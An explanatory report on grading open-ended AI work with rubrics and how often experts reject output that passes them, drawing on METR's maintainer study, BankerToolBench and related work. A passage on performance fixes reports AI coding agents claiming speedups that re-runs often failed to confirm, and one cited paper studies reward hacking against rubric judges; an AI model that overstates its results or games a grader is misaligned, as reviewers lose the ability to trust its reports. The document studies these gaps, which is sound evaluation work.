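# Evaluating AI outputs that meet specifications but fall short of expert standards

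## What a checklist score measures and what it leaves out

Much of the work people now give to AI systems, such as legal memos, medical advice and research reports, has no single correct answer. Evaluators often grade this work against a written list of requirements. A specialist might still send back an output that meets every requirement.

In an invented example, a company wants to know whether it can end a supply contract early without penalty. A lawyer asks an AI system for a client memo that sets out the facts, quotes the termination clause, discusses the two leading court decisions, lists the risks of ending the contract and stays under 1,500 words. The memo meets all five requirements. A partner at the firm would still not let it go to the client, because its only practical advice, to send a notice before the end of the month, is in the middle of a paragraph about the second court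 decision, and the memo contains no conclusion on whether the company may terminate.

The lawyer's instructions are the specification, meaning what the task explicitly asks for, including any tests the output must pass. Each stated requirement used to judge the memo is a criterion. A rubric is a set of criteria with weights or levels and a rule for combining them into a score. A checklist is a rubric that marks each criterion only as met or not met. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics in AI, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace rubrics to educational measurement and define their criteria as explicit, organised, separable from one another, and open to independent checking by different evaluators.

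The partner who reads the memo and refuses to send it makes a holistic judgement, a single verdict on the whole output without scores for separate criteria. If she picked the better of two memos, she would be making a comparative judgement, and many such choices can be combined into a ranking. An AI judge is a language model that applies a rubric or compares outputs in place of a person.

A rubric can cover more than the specification does. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 101 research tasks for AI agents, includes criteria for implicit requirements, which are points that a well-informed reader expects without asking for them, such as the side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. Chen and colleagues put these at 39.4% of the benchmark's criteria. The memo's rubric could have included "States whether the company may terminate" if somebody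 had thought of it beforehand.

### Why rubrics spread in 2025 and 2026

Older benchmarks mostly avoided open-ended work. They used multiple-choice questions or measured how much an output's wording overlapped with a reference text. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) reviews the evidence against both methods in law. In one study, help from GPT-4 raised law students' multiple-choice results by 29 percentile points but did not improve their essay results, which suggests that the two formats test different skills. On legal summaries, experts' scores correlated at only 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap.

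A rubric lists what a legal memo must contain to be acceptable, so nobody has to write an answer key covering every acceptable memo, which would be impossible. According to Nagl, the leading legal benchmarks have since 2025 adopted rubrics that experts write or seed for each task and an AI judge applies. HealthBench takes the same approach in medicine, using 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 medical conversations.

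The other attraction is that people can inspect the score. A single overall grade gives a developer little idea of why a system did badly. With a rubric, a reader who doubts a score of 85% can find the criteria behind the missing 15%, check them against the output, and dispute either the marks or the criteria. This remains a real advantage despite the weaknesses described below.

### How the score is calculated

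The usual score is a weighted sum. Sharma and colleagues write it, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where *w* is the weight of a criterion and *m* is the judge's mark: 1 if the output satisfies the criterion, 0 if it does not, and in their scheme 0.5 for partial satisfaction. A checklist has no half marks. The top of the fraction is then the sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria, and the bottom is the most that any output could earn. If all the weights are positive, the score equals coverage, the weighted share of the criteria that the output satisfies. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a software framework for rubric scoring, gives this version for a benchmark whose weights run from 1 for a nice-to-have detail to 3 for a core finding. The memo to the client scores 100% on its five requirements, whatever weights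 they carry.

Penalties are criteria with negative weights. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional questions in law and finance, uses weights from −10 to 10. One of its penalty criteria is "The response discusses IRC Section 355", for a question to which that section of the US tax code is irrelevant. When a response meets such a criterion, the numerator of its score falls and the denominator stays the same.

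*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) includes a scoring example with marks from 0 to 4. Two positive criteria with weights 10 and 5 receive marks of 4 and 2, for 50 out of a possible 60 points (83.3%). A 30-point penalty lowers the score to 20 out of 60 (33.3%). Enough penalties would make the score negative.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) counts penalties differently. Its formula gives an output credit for every penalty it avoids, then divides by the sum of all the weights with their minus signs removed. Suppose a rubric has 15 points of positive criteria and one 5-point penalty. A blank page scores zero under the first formula, but 5 out of 20, or 25%, under this one, because it avoids the mistake. Scores from two benchmarks may therefore not be comparable, even if both are called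 "rubric scores".

*RubricCraft* (2026) explains that an 85% score in its results means 85% of the maximum grade, not a success rate on tasks. The score also isn't the probability that a specialist would accept the work.

### Four ways a high score can accompany poor work

Real cases resemble the invented memo. Nagl reports a Polish study by Karp and colleagues of the exam for that country's public-procurement appeals board. An AI judge, given the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for cardinal errors, giving them 8 to 37 points. Three texts are a very small sample, and the totals alone don't show what went wrong. The rubric may have omitted a quality, the judge may have credited criteria wrongly, points earned elsewhere may have offset a critical failure,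 or the specification may have required the wrong thing. An evaluator can usually distinguish these causes by examining evidence other than the total.

The memo illustrates omission, since its rubric had no criterion for taking a position. An omission is evident when an expert rejects the work but, going through the rubric line by line, agrees with every mark. A rubric can omit even explicit requirements. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes a request for a 200-word email with a subject line and a rubric that awards points for professional tone and for correct grammar and spelling. A 900-word email without a subject line could earn all of those points.

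In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often omissions in rubrics hide clinical errors. They took an AI model's answers to medical questions, had another model insert one error into a copy of each answer while preserving the rest, and scored both versions with the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. The most common result on all three was a tie. On HealthBench, which did best, the rubric score had a 0.599 chance of ranking the original above the copy with the error, counting ties as half, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

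Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, two reviewers to a pair, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change diagnosis or management. Wrong doses were among the errors that clinicians agreed about most and rubric scores reflected least. Farrow and colleagues attribute this mainly to coverage, since a criterion can detect an error only if it names the fact that the error altered. Two other AI judges regraded a set of the HealthBench pairs and also produced ties more often than any other result, so grading mistakes by the original judge are unlikely to be the full explanation. However, the errors were planted, and nobody had verified that the original answers were free of mistakes.

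Wrong credit is an error in applying the rubric. Suppose the memo's rubric did include "states whether the company may terminate, and why", and the judge marked it as met because the memo discusses termination at length. A more careful reader who applies the same criterion to the same text will disagree, and that disagreement is a sign of wrong credit. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 instances, in the outputs of models under training, where one AI judge credited a criterion and three stronger models all rejected it. In about a third of them, the criterion had several required parts and the judge gave credit for meeting just one. In about a fifth, the output was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. All the judges were models, so "wrong" here means only that three other models disagreed with the first.

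The same researchers also had strong models judge whole responses without a rubric. If careful judges with the rubric prefer one output and equally careful judges without it prefer another, better marking will not resolve the disagreement. The more likely cause is something the rubric omits.

Compensation is easier to detect. The rubric contains the decisive criterion and the judge correctly marks it as failed, but points from easier criteria raise the total anyway. The expert's objection is therefore in the list of failed criteria, where anyone who reads the list as well as the total will find it. Sharma and colleagues observe that an overall score of 60% can mean dangerous gaps in core requirements or merely a lack of polish. For this reason, *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) records critical failures separately from the average.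 The Polish judgments may be examples of compensation. Nagl notes that the literature on marking law exams recommends defining cardinal errors in advance, with a deduction attached, but Karp and colleagues did not test whether such a rule would have caught these three judgments.

The hardest fault to see from inside an evaluation is a specification that describes the wrong output. Work can meet that specification and earn a correct high score on a complete rubric, yet be useless. The company in the example, for instance, may have needed a letter to its supplier rather than a memo. Experts who apply the rubric will confirm the high score. The problem becomes visible when someone looks at what happens after people use the work.

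*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores for sales conversations with whether the customer bought. Two of the scored dimensions showed moderate-to-large associations with sales (effect sizes of 0.74 and 0.77). A third, how well the system remembered the context of the conversation, showed practically none. The paper attributes this to the choice of dimension rather than to bad measurement, so a human judge using the same rubric would have had the same problem. However, a sale is the seller's measure of success, and a customer might value a good memory for other reasons.

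### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated judgements, or different judges, give the same result. Validity is how well a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is reliable but inaccurate.

AI judges can give consistent scores that don't distinguish better answers from worse ones. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) includes six questions whose sources published no rubric. On these, the average scores from four AI judges all fell between 0.85 and 0.88, and repeated gradings by the same judge varied less than on any other group of questions. The paper notes that a judge that gives everything 0.85 is "very stable". Such scores are uninformative unless the answers really were that similar in quality, which the paper notes only human raters could settle.

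Nagl points out that scores can correlate perfectly with human grades even if every score is three points too high. That error is harmless when the scores are used to rank systems, but it can change the decision about who passes or whether the memo may go to the client. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that people and AI judges can agree closely when applying a rubric even if its dimensions have no connection to the outcomes they are supposed to predict. Low reliability limits validity, since a score that changes with every grading is of little use for judging a particular memo, but high reliability does not show that a score is valid.

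### Substitutes for a true measure of quality

Testing validity directly would mean comparing scores with the true quality of each output, but in law nobody has a record of true quality. A legal question often has more than one defensible answer, and specialists disagree about how good a given answer is. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compares rubric scores with side-by-side choices by practising attorneys, describes the problem as circular because each method of assessment is itself a definition of quality, so its results cannot also be the standard for choosing between methods. The partner's refusal to send the memo is strong evidence about its usefulness in practice, but another partner might have sent it. Researchers therefore use three substitutes.

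The easiest way to check a score is to see whether judges agree on it. If several people independently give the memo a low score, that is some reason to trust the score. Yang and colleagues caution that judges may agree because they all respond to surface cues that are only loosely related to quality. AI judges are sensitive to length, for example. Nagl mentions a panel of three AI judges that agreed with each other more than three human examiners did, but this does not establish that the panel agreed with the examiners.

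Outside indicators come from beyond the judging process, such as a sale, an exam mark or a checkable final answer. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compared rubric scores for AI systems' attempts at biological data-analysis tasks with checks of their answers. The correlation was positive but modest, at 0.361, with a wide 95% confidence interval from 0.074 to 0.573. Among the tenth of attempts with the highest rubric scores, only 34.2% passed, so someone who relied on those scores alone would have accepted mostly failed work.

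Law rarely offers such a clear indicator. The most obvious one, whether a brief won its case, would be misleading. Yang and colleagues explain that strong briefs can lose because of bad facts or an unsympathetic judge, and weak ones can win when the law is plainly on their side.

The remaining substitute is to make outputs better or worse on purpose and check whether the scores change accordingly. Farrow and colleagues did this by planting errors, and Yang and colleagues by prompting a model to write at three levels of quality. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, applies this test when creating its rubrics, which must distinguish an authentic professional document from deliberately degraded or clearly weaker versions.

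All of this depends on the researcher being right about which version is better. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) found that physicians' answers scored higher than supposedly bad ones on expert-written medical rubrics only about 60% of the time. Either the rubrics were poor or the physicians' answers were less good than assumed, and we can't tell which from that figure. Nagl also objects that prompting for different quality levels tends to raise or lower every aspect of an answer together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they treat.

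The substitutes also miss different faults. Two judges who share a rubric can agree perfectly about the memo while both overlook its missing advice, because the rubric has no criterion for it. A deliberately spoiled copy can reveal that omission if someone thinks to remove the advice, but it won't reveal a mistaken specification, because whoever spoils the copy has already decided what a good memo is for.

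## Measuring how often experts reject work that passes

The most direct way to find out how much a checklist leaves out is to give specialists work that has passed it and ask whether they would use the work. Expert acceptance is a specialist's decision that an output is fit for use in practice as it stands. The partner who held back the client memo did not accept the memo in this sense. A single refusal is little evidence about a system, so evaluators need a sample of outputs and some idea of how often the same specialists refuse work by people.

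### How to run an acceptance study

Suppose the law firm's AI system has written several hundred client memos, and the firm wants to know how often a partner would send a memo that passes the checklist. It first draws a random sample of passing memos for partners to review. It also adds a few failing memos, because a checklist can also reject good work, and the firm can't find those cases if partners see only passing memos.

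The firm then adds memos that its own associates wrote for similar requests. These form the human baseline, and the partners judge them under the same conditions as the AI outputs. The baseline is needed because partners send back many associates' memos too. If the AI system has an acceptance rate of 50%, it is slightly behind the associates if their rate is 55%, but far behind if their rate is 95%.

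Before the review, someone removes anything that shows who or what wrote each memo and shuffles the pile. A partner accepts each memo or asks for revisions, picks the main reason for any refusal from a short list, and adds a comment. The reasons distinguish a refusal over a misread termination clause from one over an awkward heading.

The firm reports the AI system's acceptance rate next to the associates' rate, with a margin of error for each. If partners accept 30 of 60 AI memos, the rate is 50% and the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of

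$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%, and halving the margin would take four times as many memos. Even this is optimistic if one strict partner reads half of the pile, because the formula treats the 60 decisions as independent.

### METR's study of code that passes its tests

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, followed essentially this procedure in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). The study drew on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues (bug reports or feature requests) from 12 open-source software projects. A model reads the issue and writes a code change, which counts as a solution if it passes automated tests. In the actual projects, a contributor submits a change as a pull request (PR), and a maintainer,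 one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the shared code.

METR hired four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes, covering 95 issues, written by four versions of Anthropic's Claude and by OpenAI's GPT-5. The counts for each model add up to 265 changes that had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The tests had rejected good work on one of the 27 issues concerned, so METR treated every failing change as one that a maintainer would refuse, although the 31 were not a random sample.

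The maintainers reviewed the changes in private copies of the code on GitHub, where the projects handle real contributions. They knew that some of the changes came from people but not which ones. Since several models had attempted the same issues, METR divided the work into rounds in which each issue appeared at most once. It found no sign that maintainers grew stricter or more lenient as an issue reappeared in later rounds.

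Unlike in ordinary review, the maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, although METR told them the changes had passed tests. METR also asked them not to require new tests with a change, which made it easier for the models' changes to be accepted.

For the human baseline, the maintainers reviewed 47 of the original changes written by people, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted 68%, rejecting about a third of the work their own projects had once approved. Most of these rejections concerned finishing touches, since the maintainers judged the human changes to be on average 90% of the way to mergeable. Still, without this baseline, readers would have attributed every rejection of AI work to the AI systems, including those that come from reviewers' differing standards.

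Averaged over the five models, the share of issues solved according to the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share solved to the maintainers' satisfaction. After adjustment for the human baseline, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, which is far too large to be chance. It appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Only one maintainer judged the pytest solutions, so it is impossible to tell whether the project or the person was more demanding.

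Both gaps cover all the issues, including those on which a model failed the tests. Together they imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that maintainers accepted its work on about 23%. On these figures, maintainers accepted roughly two in five of the AI changes that passed, compared with just over two in three of the human ones. The law firm in the example would want the equivalent of that AI acceptance rate for its memos. A report of a "24-point gap" should specify which of these quantities it means.

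### Why the maintainers refused

METR asked for one main reason per refusal. The least serious reason was poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions. A more serious reason was that the change solved the issue but broke something elsewhere. The most serious was that the change did not properly fix the original problem, even though it had passed tests written to check for that. Refusals for this last reason point to gaps in the tests, much as the memo's missing conclusion pointed to a gap in its rubric.

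The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes did not resolve the issue. The next model, Claude Opus 4, had a barely higher acceptance rate than 3.7 Sonnet, but many issues had moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, progress that is not visible in the acceptance rate alone. The improvement from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

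Formal mathematics is a cleaner case because a computer can verify that a proof is correct. Contributors to Mathlib, a shared library of such proofs, must still convince reviewers that their work follows the library's conventions and is general enough for others to reuse. In *MATHLIBPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) collected 15,895 versions of contributions that had passed the automatic build checks. Of these, 4,486 were later revised or never merged. The researchers' selection rules determined that proportion, so it isn't a rejection rate, but it does show that reviewers still have a good deal to decide after a proof is verified.

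The Mathlib histories also show that a refusal is often temporary. In 3,687 cases, the dataset pairs an early version that passed the checks with a later version of the same contribution that the library accepted. An accept-or-revise decision on the early version therefore measures whether it was ready, but not how much work remained. To the law firm, a memo that needs one sentence moved is worth far more than one that needs rewriting. For this reason, METR's maintainers estimated progress alongside their decisions.

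### Adjusting for the human baseline

METR's adjustment divides the acceptance rate for AI work by the rate for human work. If maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of issues, and they accept 68% of human changes, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%.$$

All of the human changes pass the tests, so a model's test score doesn't change. Only the maintainers' acceptance rate rises, so the gap shrinks from 34.9 points to 24.2.

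Dividing the model's acceptance rate by the rate for human work makes sense if reviewers sometimes reject good work but never accept bad work. Suppose half of a model's changes are as good as the human ones and the rest are unacceptable. Reviewers who wrongly reject 32% of good work would accept 34% of the model's changes, and dividing that by the 68% acceptance rate for good work gives the correct share of one half.

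Reviewers also accept some bad work. If they accepted 10% of the unacceptable changes, an observed acceptance rate of 34% would mean that only about 41% of the changes were good (0.68 × 0.41 + 0.10 × 0.59 ≈ 0.34). The adjusted score of 50% would then be too high. An evaluator could estimate how often reviewers accept bad work by including deliberately flawed changes among those they review.

The 68% baseline is also an estimate, with a margin of about 13 points in either direction because it comes from only 47 human changes. Within that margin, the model's adjusted score could be anywhere from 42% (if the true baseline is 81%) to 62% (if it is 55%), compared with 34% before adjustment. METR's published intervals leave this uncertainty out. They also treat each code change as independent, although several models worked on the same issues and only four people made the decisions. The standard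 error of 2.7 is therefore probably somewhat too low, but not by enough to cast doubt on a gap of this size.

The baseline does not make the study a fair comparison between people and AI systems, because the human changes were finished work that contributors had usually been able to improve after reviewers commented, whereas each model had one attempt and no feedback. Some maintainers may also have recognised a change that their project had merged years before. If that made them more willing to accept it, the baseline is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low.

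METR checked whether the strictness of the merge decision caused the gap. It counted a change as good enough if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human changes meet. The models' adjusted scores were again around half of their test scores, so rejections of nearly mergeable changes don't explain the gap.

### How far the result carries

Whether the gap is growing is much less certain. Test scores rose faster than maintainer acceptance by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was in the opposite direction. METR describes this evidence as only suggestive, and forecasting from it would be unwise.

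METR also expressed the gap in terms of time, by estimating how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when tests judged success and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. The benchmark contains a narrow range of task lengths, so the exact figures involve extrapolation. METR considers the large gap between the two estimates robust, but not any difference in how fast they are improving.

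METR says it has not found a limit on what AI systems can do, since better instructions or a round of reviewer comments might fix many of the problems with code quality. It still considers benchmarks useful for ranking models, even when their scores exaggerate how much usable work a model produces. It suspects that the same caution applies to benchmarks of office work such as GDPval.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so the size of the gap for current systems is unknown. The study's procedure can still be used to measure it.

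METR published a smaller comparison in 2025, in which its own staff reviewed one model's passing solutions to 18 tasks, knowing that an AI system had written them. The later study improved on this by using real maintainers as reviewers, hiding the source of each solution from them, testing five models on more tasks, and adding a human baseline. The two studies' results are not comparable because the earlier tasks were much bigger. Human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

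### A score threshold for bankers' work

An acceptance study is expensive because it needs experts every time. A cheaper method is to have experts judge some outputs once, find the rubric score above which they tend to accept the work, and use that score from then on. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) did this for investment banking. Its 100 tasks are the kind that junior bankers do, such as building a spreadsheet model of a merger or preparing slides for a client. Experienced bankers wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of 150 criteria per rubric.

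To connect scores with acceptance, 21 bankers made 172 evaluations of work by two of the stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They rated how close each output was to something they would send to their boss, from 1 (unusable) to 5 (sendable as it is). No output received a 5, so Lau and colleagues also counted a 4 ("needs light edits") as acceptable, which is a looser standard than strict expert acceptance.

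They then looked for the score that best separated acceptable outputs from the others and settled on 0.8, or 80% coverage of the weighted criteria. Outputs at or above this score were 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable:

$$\frac{P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{score} \geq 0.8)}{P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{score} < 0.8)} = 3.35$$

For comparison, a second banker was 3.68 times as likely to accept an output that the first had accepted as one that the first had rejected. Lau and colleagues conclude that the threshold predicts a banker's opinion almost as well as another banker's opinion does. However, they chose the threshold because it gave the best ratio on these same 172 evaluations, so its ratio would probably be lower on new outputs. The ratio between two bankers did not benefit from this kind of selection.

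The more serious difficulty is that a ratio doesn't reveal how many outputs were acceptable. Rates of 67% and 20% give a ratio of 3.35, and so do 6.7% and 2%. Lau and colleagues report the ratio for their threshold without the two rates behind it. The omission matters when they use the threshold to describe models. GPT-5.4, the best model, reached 0.8 on 16% of the tasks, and they interpret such pass rates as the approximate share of outputs that are nearly good enough to send. The two invented pairs of rates lead to very different conclusions about the same model:

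| Acceptable at 0.8 or above | Acceptable below 0.8 | Acceptable overall, if 16% of outputs reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 20% | 28% |
| 6.7% | 2% | 2.8% |

A bank deciding whether to skip human review of high-scoring work needs the figure in the first column. At 67%, one in three of the outputs it sent out would be unacceptable, and at 6.7%, nearly all of them would be. The finding that no output could be sent without changes is more informative for this decision than the ratio because its meaning is clear.

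Even the 0% figure has no human baseline. Bankers completed all the tasks, taking five hours on average, but the 172 evaluations covered only AI outputs. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the work that their projects had already merged, and bankers might likewise refuse to call a colleague's first draft sendable. Some of the bankers' work would surely have received a 5, and mixing a few dozen of their files in with the AI outputs would have shown how much.

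An experiment by Lau and colleagues bears on METR's remark about better instructions. They had bankers write down what an experienced colleague would know without being told, first the relevant professional conventions and then the expected layout. Adding each of these to the request raised the models' scores significantly, so part of the shortfall came from expectations missing from the specification. However, the experiment measured only rubric scores, not whether bankers would accept more of the resulting work.

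### Merges in everyday use

Public code is a cheaper source of acceptance decisions, since GitHub records whether each pull request is merged. Hua (2026) used these records in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* to ask whether developers get more pull requests merged when they switch to a model with a higher benchmark score.

A US export control directive made one of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, unavailable for 19 days in June 2026. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua used the suspension to follow 297 developers who had used Fable 5 beforehand and compare them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The second group shows what would have changed without the suspension, for example because of holidays, so any additional change in the first group is more likely to come from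 the switch in models.

Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Hua also examined five ordinary upgrades, in which 1,208 developers chose to move to a newer model. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 0.2. Neither result is statistically significant, and both intervals rule out a large improvement in the merge rate.

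A merge in these data is very different from acceptance by METR's maintainers, who accepted roughly 40% of outsiders' passing changes. Hua examined 2,019 of the pull requests and found that the submitters had merged 95% of them themselves, and that 90% had no recorded approval from anyone else. Before the upgrades, developers were already merging 94.5% of their work within a week, so even a perfect new model could have raised that rate by only 5.5 points.

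Some of Hua's other measures had more room to improve. About 19% of the pull requests with automatic checks failed at least one, and the upgrades changed that share by only 0.3 points (interval −1.4 to 2.0). The share merged within an hour, around three quarters, did not change either. Hua favors the explanation that developers mostly give these systems tasks the older model could already handle. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that better models save time or produce cleaner code in ways that developers' own merge decisions don't reflect. The study is good evidence that benchmark gains did not raise merge rates, but it provides little evidence about whether an independent expert would have accepted more of the work.

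### Accepted work that fails to deliver

Even an independent reviewer can accept work that doesn't do its job. Claims that software runs faster are unusually easy to check, because anyone can time the old and new versions. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, gathered 1,262 pull requests in which AI coding agents claimed to fix slow or wasteful code. In one, an agent reported cutting the time to find free calendar slots from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer approved the change and another merged it within 70 minutes, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

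Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged fixes. By their criterion, 18 delivered the claimed gain, three sped up the software by less than claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or made things worse. Of the 30 fixes, 14 also changed how the software behaved on inputs the tests did not cover. A changed result on an unusual input can be harmless, but a reviewer who accepts a fix for speed presumably expects the results to stay the same.

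The sample is small, so the 60% success rate has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Qi and colleagues drew the sample from merged fixes that also changed a test, so it may not represent merged fixes in general. Their data end in October 2025, before the current generation of models. Still, even at the top of that range, about one in five accepted fixes would fall short of what it claimed to do, so acceptance doesn't prove quality.

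The rejections may have been better founded. The researchers managed to run 23 rejected fixes, and the claimed gain held up in only six. However, this test was rougher, with three repetitions, and it counted a claim as confirmed if the software achieved half the promised improvement. The two success rates therefore don't measure how well maintainers tell good fixes from bad ones. The maintainers' reasoning can't settle this either, because they gave no reason for 61% of the rejections.

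Fixes with tests were accepted no more often than fixes without them, but acceptance did vary with the project's history. Projects that had rarely merged agents' earlier pull requests merged 33% of the performance fixes, compared with 84% for projects that had usually merged them. The difference isn't necessarily favouritism, because teams with a good history may assign agents more suitable work. Either way, an acceptance rate from real projects partly reflects the projects themselves.

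When Lau and colleagues questioned the bankers who had compared pairs of outputs, many admitted that they had not checked whether the key figures in a spreadsheet came from live formulas or were typed in as fixed numbers. In banking, a model with fixed numbers is useless because nothing updates when somebody changes an assumption. The long rubric included this check, which the experts had forgotten to make. A rejection of passing work usually reveals a fault in the work or a gap in the rubric, but when an expert and a rubric disagree, the expert may have missed something.

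An acceptance study should therefore verify any claims in the outputs that can be checked. The law firm, for example, could look up every case cited in a subset of the accepted memos. It is better to do this after the partners have decided, because they may read more carefully than usual if they know a check will follow.

### Reviewers who know that an AI wrote the work

If partners know that an AI system wrote a memo, they may look harder for mistakes or dislike the idea. Either would lower the acceptance rate even if the memo were the same. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people with code review experience how they treat pull requests by AI systems. Respondents said that AI authorship alone is not a reason to reject a pull request. They said they look for a limited scope, an explanation of why the change suits the project, evidence of testing,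 and a person who answers questions and will maintain the code.

These are statements about behaviour, and people who mark AI work down may not notice that they do it, or may prefer not to say so. Records of actual decisions show what people did but not why. Qi and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Wyrich and others in which projects merged 37% of pull requests by bots and 73% of those by people, but bots and people propose different kinds of changes, and the bots of that time differed from today's coding agents. A direct test would show the same output to two groups of experts and tell only one group that an AI system wrote it.

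Hiding the source of each output is the best available protection, but it is imperfect. METR concedes that maintainers could sometimes have guessed the source from the style of the code. After reviewers have made their decisions, an evaluator can ask them to guess who wrote each output and check whether they were harsher on work they thought was AI-written. If their guesses are no better than chance, the blinding succeeded.

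Blinding also removes information that a reviewer may have good reason to use. The respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey cared about who would be responsible for the code after the merge, and a partner might reasonably ask whether any lawyer has read the cases a memo cites. A blinded study measures how acceptable the text is. How often the firm will send AI-written memos also depends on those assurances, so estimating that rate requires a second group of partners who know where each memo came from.

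## Finding the qualities that experts notice and checklists omit

A partner who rejects a memo often knows that something is wrong before she can say what. METR asked its maintainers for one main reason per rejection, which is enough to count rejections by type but not to write a new criterion. To improve a rubric, an evaluator needs to learn what the expert reacted to, in enough detail that someone else could look for it.

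### How to draw out unwritten standards

The simplest method is to collect the comments on rejected memos and group them by the change that would resolve them. For example, opening the memo with its conclusion may resolve "too long", "get to the point" and "where's the answer?" If complaints from several partners fall into the same group, the evaluator has a candidate criterion.

Experts give more detail when they edit a draft than when they comment on it. A law firm partner, for example, can correct a memo until she would send it, then label each change with the fault it fixes. If she moves the advice into the first sentence and cuts a page of case history, those edits show what she wanted, even if she only calls them tidying up.

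An evaluator can also show the expert two memos that both meet the checklist and ask why one is better. This works best if the memos are nearly alike. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) point out in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* that a preference between two outputs reveals little when they differ in many ways and are equally flawed. They suggest pairing an output with an edited copy of itself. With legal memos, the copy could differ only in where the advice appears.

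Some requirements occur to people only when they read real outputs. Few lawyers would think to write "the cited cases exist" before they had seen a memo that cited an invented case. The evaluator therefore reads a batch of outputs with the experts, revises the criteria and reads another batch, until the experts stop raising new kinds of complaint.

Experts can be wrong about what influenced them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people judged AI answers over three rounds and treated length and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. They also merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions and gave different explanations even when their scores were unanimous. A partner who praises a memo's depth may be reacting to its footnotes. To check, the evaluator can add worthless footnotes to another memo and see whether the partner's opinion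 of it rises.

### Sadler's case against fixed criteria

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), the education researcher D. Royce Sadler argued that no list of criteria drawn up in advance can be complete. The paper is about university work that has no single right answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. Any rubric for such work includes only a few of the many criteria that could apply. A typical rubric contains 6 to 12, but Sadler had once collected more than 50 for written work from published lists, and even that collection was not exhaustive. When a teacher applies the same few criteria to every essay, some essays will have an important feature that none of them covers.

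Sadler believes that some qualities cannot be put into words, so adding criteria helps only up to a point. Teachers learn to recognise these qualities through experience and pass on that ability by judging work together. The meaning of a criterion is also less fixed than it looks. Two criteria that seem separate on paper, such as "coherence" and "structure", can blur together when a teacher applies them to an essay.

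Markers encounter essays that are brilliant overall but not outstanding on every criterion, and mediocre essays that do well on every criterion. Sometimes a marker can name the missing quality, which Sadler calls an emergent criterion, but can't use it because the university has told students that only the listed criteria count. According to Sadler, markers commonly respond by adjusting the marks on the listed criteria until the total matches the grade they believe in. Anyone who later reads the rubric will see a low mark for "structure", for example, but not the real objection. To avoid this, an evaluator of AI outputs can ask experts for an overall verdict separately from the criteria and leave room for reasons that aren't on the list.

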